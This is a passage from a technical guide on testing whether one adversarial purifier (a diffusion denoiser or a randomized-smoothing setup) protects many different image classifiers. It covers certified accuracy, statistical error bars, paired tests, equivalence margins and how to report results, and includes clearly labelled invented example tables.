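| Vision transformer | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% |
| WRN-28-10, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% |

At a radius of 0.5, the original transformer was 7.3 points ahead of the original WideResNet. The transformer's pretraining on a much larger image collection, rather than its architecture, may explain the gap. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images brought it level with the original transformer. But fine-tuning changes the protected model's weights, so only the first two rows are evidence that one purifier can protect different models.

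Another of their experiments suggests that much of the gap came from the denoiser, and that a better one can make the choice of classifier matter much less. Carlini and colleagues normally denoised each copy in a single pass, because repeated random denoising tends to add false details. With a single pass at σ = 0.5, the WideResNet classified 64.0% of the denoised images correctly and the transformer 71.6%. A more elaborate deterministic sampler raised these figures to 73.0% and 73.1%. At σ = 1.0, the same change reduced a 15-point gap to 0.2 points. These are ordinary accuracies on denoised images, not certified ones, and the better sampler needs 35 network evaluations per copy instead of one.

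The transformer's lead is also the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with white-box attacks, where a WRN-28-10 did much better than a transformer. The two tests used different transformers, with clean accuracy of 97.9% in the certified test and 90.6% in the attack test. Neither result shows that one architecture family is generally easier to protect.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

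On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, using BEiT, a large transformer. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues reached 74% and 64% with a smaller transformer from the same family in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), although they tested only 100 images. They fine-tuned the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. Without fine-tuning, the same classifier reached 62% and 54%, so the improvement came from adapting the protected model.

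Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merged the denoiser and classifier into one network. They report an average improvement of 5.3% over the 2022 method on ImageNet, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. The merged network has no separate denoiser to put in front of another classifier.

The noise level is also a problem for a shared purifier, because no single level works best at both small and large radii, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) show in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. With a transformer on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gave 57.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0, while σ = 0.5 gave 49.5% and 28.6%. They add a second network that chooses the noise level for each image. This network is trained on the radii measured for a particular classifier, so a tester should count that classifier as exposed.

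The 57.0% figure also shows why results from different papers should be compared with caution. Sun and colleagues reran the 2022 method with apparently the same diffusion model and transformer, but their result was six points below the 63.0% that Carlini and colleagues had reported. They used a tenth as many noisy copies, which probably explains only part of the difference. The difference is almost as large as the original gap between the transformer and the WideResNet. The same caution applies to the 45.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 that Hedayatnia and colleagues reported for a ResNet-110 behind this diffusion model.

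Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certified three transformer image encoders. They guaranteed that an encoder's description of the image would stay similar under attack, rather than that a label would stay the same. Each encoder had its own denoiser and a second module to refine its output, yet the average certified radius at σ = 0.5 ranged from 0.363 to 0.514.

None of these studies compares a convolutional network with a transformer behind one denoiser. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a single BEiT classifier and 250 images. *CertMask* (2025) tests both types of network, with 75.5% robust accuracy for a vision transformer and 68.5% for a ResNet, but it defends against adversarial patches by masking parts of the image. So the 2022 experiment is still the most direct comparison among these studies.

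### Certified budgets are much smaller than attacked ones

A certified radius of 0.32 can't be compared directly with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, because the radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, while the budget limits the change to each value. On ImageNet, the largest 4/255 change has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, 19 times the certified radius. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.32 moves each value by only a fifth of one colour level, so the certificate doesn't cover a change of one level everywhere.

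The certificate does cover some changes that the maximum-norm budget forbids, such as moving a single colour value by 80 levels, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists maximum-norm attacks beside Euclidean certificates of the same numerical size, but warns that this comparison doesn't prove that the certificate covers the attacks.

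Adding more noise would not easily close the gap. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, even if every copy were labeled correctly. At σ = 1.0, the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system had already fallen to 60.0% without an attack and 13.1% at a radius of 3.

For a fair comparison, a tester has to attack the smoothed system with a Euclidean budget. Xia and colleagues did this with full access to each encoder and its added modules. At a perturbation length of 0.5, they could certify 37.2% of images for the CLIP encoder and 22.0% for EVA-CLIP, a smaller transformer. Their strongest attack left 100% and 92.2% of images protected, respectively. The true share of protected images for each encoder lies between its two figures, and these ranges are too wide to show how much the two encoders differ.

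### Using certificates alongside attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. An image without a certificate may still be hard to attack. If an attack changes the vote inside a certified radius, either the code has a bug or the certificate is false by chance, which has a 0.1% probability.

Certification involves no attack, so a weak attack on one model can't distort a comparison between architectures. The tester can give every classifier the same noisy images, at one noise level, and compare the certified radii.

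The guarantee applies to the smoothed vote, not to a single purification run. One run of DiffPure is like a single vote, so if the correct class has a probability of 0.9, one run in ten fails even without an attack. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.2 could lower that probability to 0.68 without changing the majority. The certified accuracy of a 10,000-copy vote therefore doesn't apply to a system that purifies each image once.

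A system that does vote would normally use far fewer copies than the tester. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 copies. With 100 copies, the system abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie, which makes the system abstain more often even within the certified radius. An attack test should therefore use as many copies as the deployed system does and count abstentions as failures.

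*LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing for its small risk of false certificates and for needing thousands of passes per image. Its own guarantees are deterministic but require specially built networks, so they don't help with an existing classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

Even the standard method can take much less compute than a full white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues ran 825 CIFAR-10 images per second through their denoiser and transformer on one A100. At that speed, certifying 500 images with 10,000 copies each takes under two hours. The denoised copies don't depend on the classifier, so a tester can save and reuse them for every protected model.

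## Counting, comparing and reporting the results

Robust accuracy measured with an attack or a certificate would change with other test images or other random runs of the purifier, and the conclusion about whether the purifier works across models could change with other protected models. A tester has to estimate these three uncertainties separately. For example, ten thousand images can be enough to estimate one transformer's robust accuracy precisely, but they provide no information about another transformer's.

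### Uncertainty from the images

If a defended pair classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and n beside every score. When Li and colleagues tested their shared ADBM purifier on 512 images, the standard error was 2.2 points for the WideResNet's 45.1% and 2.0 points for the transformer's 28.9%.

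The standard error of the difference between two results is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The architecture gap of 16.2 points has a 95% interval of 10.4 to 22.0, so sampling error can't explain it. The transformer's retraining gap of 2.0 points has an interval of −3.6 to 7.6, which includes zero. Li and colleagues ran each attack three times, but apparently on the same images, so the repeats don't reduce the sampling error. Even with new images each time, the interval would still include zero, running from −1.2 to 5.2.

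Smaller tests are common on ImageNet. Du and colleagues measured a 12-point difference between two convolutional networks on 100 images, which has a confidence interval of −0.3 to 24.3 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation behind this interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation fails completely at the extremes. For example, if a model gets all 64 attacked images wrong, it gives a standard error of zero, while an exact calculation shows that the true robust accuracy could be as high as 4.6%. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals work better for small samples, and the software library *evalci* (2026) provides both.

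### Uncertainty from random runs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance of a score into two parts. For a purifier, these are the variance between images, after averaging each image's score over runs, and the variance between runs on the same image, averaged over images. Repeating a test on the same images measures only the variation between runs.

Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. With 50 scoring runs per image, the three results had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, but the sampling error with 60 images is about 6.4 points. A reader who saw "56.67% ± 1.67%" would think the result much more precise than it is.

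Extra scoring runs are still worthwhile because they take little time. With an energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds to rescore a saved image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a test's items, scoring each item four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it.

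The tester should average the runs for each image, then calculate the standard error across images. Treating fifty runs on 512 images as 25,600 independent results would wrongly shrink the standard error for the WideResNet from 2.2 points to 0.3.

### Comparing purifiers on the same images

A tester can detect smaller differences by comparing two purifiers image by image. Both purifiers start from the same clean images, and each faces an attack computed for it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that items on which two systems are both right or both wrong do not show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If the purifiers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one.

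The following results are invented. In both cases, the classifier gets 148 of 512 images right with the shared purifier and 158 with the dedicated one. These counts match the percentages for Li and colleagues' transformer.

| Invented results | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with both purifiers | 146 | 118 |
| Correct only with the dedicated purifier | 12 | 40 |
| Correct only with the shared purifier | 2 | 30 |
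| Wrong with both | 352 | 324 |
| Retraining gap | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.5 to 3.4 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.013 | 0.28 |

With b and c disagreements in the two directions, the exact p-value is 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c. In the first case, 14 coin tosses have 16,384 possible outcomes, and 106 of them have two heads or fewer, a probability of 0.0065. This doubles to 0.013 because the test allows for a difference in either direction. The same two-point gap is convincing in the first case but could easily be chance in the other, and the totals alone don't distinguish the two cases.

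The test's sensitivity also depends on the number of disagreements. If a share d of the n images produces a disagreement, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 · √(d/n), which is 2.0 percentage points in the first case and 4.6 in the second. To detect a one-point difference, the tester needs about 2,100 images in the first case and 10,700 in the second. The second number is larger than the CIFAR-10 test set. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also finds that detecting a one-point difference takes thousands of shared test items.

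A purifier's randomness creates extra disagreements, and averaging over runs removes many of them. In Wang's example of a 164-question programming test for language models, two models' scores had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over runs lowered the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

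When an image's results are averaged over several runs, its score is a fraction instead of right or wrong, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The tester can instead use a paired bootstrap, which recalculates the average difference many times on images drawn at random from the test set. With single runs and few disagreements, the exact McNemar test is safer. *Lost in the Request* (2026) notes that the bootstrap then treats a handful of events as a stable average and finds significance too easily.

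### What "comparable" has to mean

Failing to find a difference between two purifiers doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments, 59 of which claimed equivalence because a test for a difference had not been significant.

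Proving exact equality would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out, so researchers choose a margin in advance. They calculate an interval for the difference, usually at 90%, and call the treatments equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Lin and colleagues used this method in their November 2026 purification study, with a margin of five points, to compare one purifier with and without a component that determines where to add more noise. On 273 web pages, the two versions differed in robust accuracy by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 4.0. That interval supports equivalence within five points but not within three.

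Someone who shares a purifier cares only whether it is worse than a dedicated one, so the tester can use a one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test. For Li and colleagues' transformer, the published totals rule out a loss of more than 6.7 points with 95% confidence. A 6.7-point margin would be meaningless here, because even the untuned purifier was only 5.9 points worse than the dedicated one and would count as "comparable" on the measured figures. The margin should be much smaller than the expected benefit of tuning.

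Testing for equivalence within a small margin requires a large sample. For two rates near 30%, an unpaired test needs about 4,000 images per purifier to narrow the 95% interval for their difference to two points either side. That interval would fit within a two-point margin only if the two measured rates were identical. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* sets out the usual method for equivalence trials. By that method, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 9,000 images per purifier, even if the true rates are equal. Attacking that many images would take about 30 days on one A100 at the speed estimated earlier for a five-step purifier. A paired test would need only about 600 images with as few disagreements as in the first invented case, or 2,900 with as many as in the second.

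### From the tested models to the whole family

A model passes if its robust accuracy is above the promised level after allowing for sampling error. For a promise of 40% tested on 512 images, the measured accuracy must be about 44% or more. A result between 36% and 44% is undecided.

If a share q of a family would fail, the chance that m models drawn randomly from it all pass is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/m), the largest share of failures still plausible at 95% confidence.

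| Randomly drawn models, all passing | Share of the family that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Claiming that a purifier protects at least nine in ten models requires testing 29 models with no failures, or 46 with one failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly notes that observing no rare errors in a sample doesn't establish that their rate is zero. Even if the two new classifiers in *AMRM-Pure* had been chosen at random and had both passed an agreed threshold, more than three quarters of the model family could still fail.

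Few tests use a random sample of models. Researchers pick popular networks with public weights, which may be better trained than most, and many of these networks share training images or even pretrained weights. Miller shows that when test questions come in groups and the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. The same applies to models. If the scores of every pair of m models have correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, nine models are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones. The report should therefore group three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

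Using more images doesn't help with this problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between models and between the programs that run them, and warns that adding tasks won't always make a leaderboard reliable. With only five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) could not precisely estimate how far differences in the safety of language models would persist under other test conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

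The report should give the range and standard deviation of robust accuracy across models, and a prediction interval for a new model. Suppose five models have robust accuracies of 45%, 42%, 40%, 38% and 30%. The mean is 39% and the standard deviation is 5.7 points. If the models are a random sample from a roughly bell-shaped population, the 95% confidence interval for the population mean is 32% to 46%, and the 95% prediction interval for one new model is 22% to 56%. A user with one classifier to protect needs the prediction interval because it covers the variation between individual models.

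### Which images to count

Some researchers score every test image, while others leave out images that were misclassified before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends a common clean-correct subset, which includes an image only if every system in the comparison classifies it correctly without an attack. This avoids counting errors the systems would have made anyway as successful attacks.

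The choice can change both the percentages and the ranking. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, for example, both models classify 750 of the clean images correctly.

| Images counted | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 450 of 1,000 (45.0%) | 400 of 1,000 (40.0%) |
| Those each model gets right when clean | 450 of 900 (50.0%) | 400 of 780 (51.3%) |
| Those both models get right when clean | 420 of 750 (56.0%) | 390 of 750 (52.0%) |

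The transformer scores higher in the middle row, but that row compares the models on different images. The last row uses the same images for both models, though this common subset is easier than average. Adding a weak model to the test would shrink the subset further and probably raise every model's score. A tester should report the result on all images, because that is what a user will experience, and the result on the common subset, because it separates damage by the attacker from ordinary errors.

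Readers may have to work out which images a published figure covers. Du and colleagues' comparison table includes a figure of 54.69% from another paper's attack on a discrete diffusion purifier, with a clean accuracy of 100%. In Du and colleagues' own test, the clean accuracy was about 86%. The other team most likely counted only images that were classified correctly to begin with. If so, 54.69% corresponds to about 47% of all images. Lin and colleagues state that they attacked only the 273 of 300 held-out pages that the undefended agent had answered correctly. One purifier kept 83.2% accuracy on those pages. Over all 300 pages, its accuracy could be anywhere from 75.7% to 84.7%, depending on the other 27.

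With a random purifier, the tester should choose the subset by majority over many clean runs, then use new runs for scoring.

### Many comparisons at once

Seven independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm when there are no real differences. With 20 comparisons, the chance is 64%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares seven ways of using a language model, corrects for this with Holm's method. Lin and colleagues also used Holm's method for the tests on their held-out data.

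To apply Holm's method to m comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that one and all the rest as not significant. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two are significant and the last two are not, although 0.03 would have been significant if it were the only comparison.

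Whether a cross-model claim needs a correction for multiple tests depends on the conclusion. If the tester accepts the claim only when every model passes its own 5% test, no correction is necessary, because a single weak model is enough to block a false conclusion. If the tester rejects the claim because one of seven models fell short, the correction matters, since even when all seven are adequate, one may look inadequate by chance. It also matters when a developer searches many models for one on which the new purifier is significantly better.

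### Averages, worst models and missing results

Suppose eight convolutional networks each have 48% robust accuracy behind a purifier and one transformer has 12%. The average is 44% and the median is 48%, so both look like success despite the transformer's low accuracy. Li and colleagues described the shared purifier as comparable by citing the transformer's average over three norms, 43.2%, which is far above its maximum-norm result.

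The main result should be the worst model's robust accuracy, with the full table beside it. The lowest of several measured accuracies tends to be slightly too low, because a model can rank last partly through bad luck, so the tester should repeat the attack on that model with new images.

The results table should mark each empty cell as not attempted, crashed or unfinished. A crashed attack isn't evidence that a model is robust. The largest networks are also the most likely to run out of memory, so leaving them out can bias the comparison.

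The example table below uses invented numbers for a claim of at least 25% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. The test used 1,000 images. With the purifier in front of them, all six models correctly classified 480 of these images before any attack.

| Protected model | Role | Clean accuracy, without → with purifier | Robust accuracy, all images (95% interval) | Robust accuracy, common subset | Outcome |
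|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet | Exposed | 76.0% → 69.1% | 31.0% (28.2–33.9) | 52.1% | Passes |
| Modern convolutional network | Held out | 82.0% → 75.4% | 34.2% (31.3–37.2) | 55.8% | Passes |
| Windowed transformer | Held out | 81.1% → 74.0% | 29.5% (26.8–32.4) | 49.8% | Passes |
| Mobile network | Held out | 71.8% → 61.5% | 22.4% (19.9–25.1) | 41.9% | Undecided |
| Plain transformer | Held out | 79.9% → 73.2% | 18.1% (15.8–20.6) | 30.8% | Fails |
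| CLIP transformer | Held out | 68.3% → 62.0% | Crashed (out of memory) | – | Unknown |

The five measured results average 27.0%, which is above the promised level, but the plain transformer's result still refutes the claim because its shortfall remains statistically significant after Holm's correction. The mobile network also falls short, but not by enough to be significant after the correction.

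A note under the table should give the purifier's version and settings, the attack's steps and purifier runs, the number of scoring runs, and the outcome of the convergence checks for each model. If the tester also publishes the results for each image, others can make paired comparisons and calculate how often all the models fail on the same image.

### Questions for a reader of someone else's report

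| Question | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Did every model get the same purifier? | The noise level or number of steps changes between models |
| Which classifiers shaped the purifier? | The report doesn't name the training classifier, or counts it among the new ones |
| How different are the new models? | A broad claim rests on close relatives, as in *AMRM-Pure* |
| Did the attack go through both purifier and classifier? | Robust accuracy is almost as high as clean accuracy, as with the 68.75% and 71.88% that *MANI-Pure* reports for a CLIP model |
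| Was the attack equally complete on each model? | The report has convergence checks for one model only, or none |
| How many images did the test use? | The number is missing, or every percentage is a multiple of 1/64 |
| What does the "±" measure? | It covers repeated runs on the same images and ignores the choice of images |
| Which images count? | Clean accuracy is exactly 100% |
| What does "comparable" mean? | There is no margin, or the only evidence is a non-significant difference |
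| How many comparisons did the researchers make? | They highlight one significant result out of many, without a correction |
| What do the averages hide? | The report gives a mean over models or norms without the separate results |
| Which results are missing? | The largest models appear under weak attacks but not under the strongest |
| Do the numbers agree with each other? | Identical figures appear under two model names, or a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box one |
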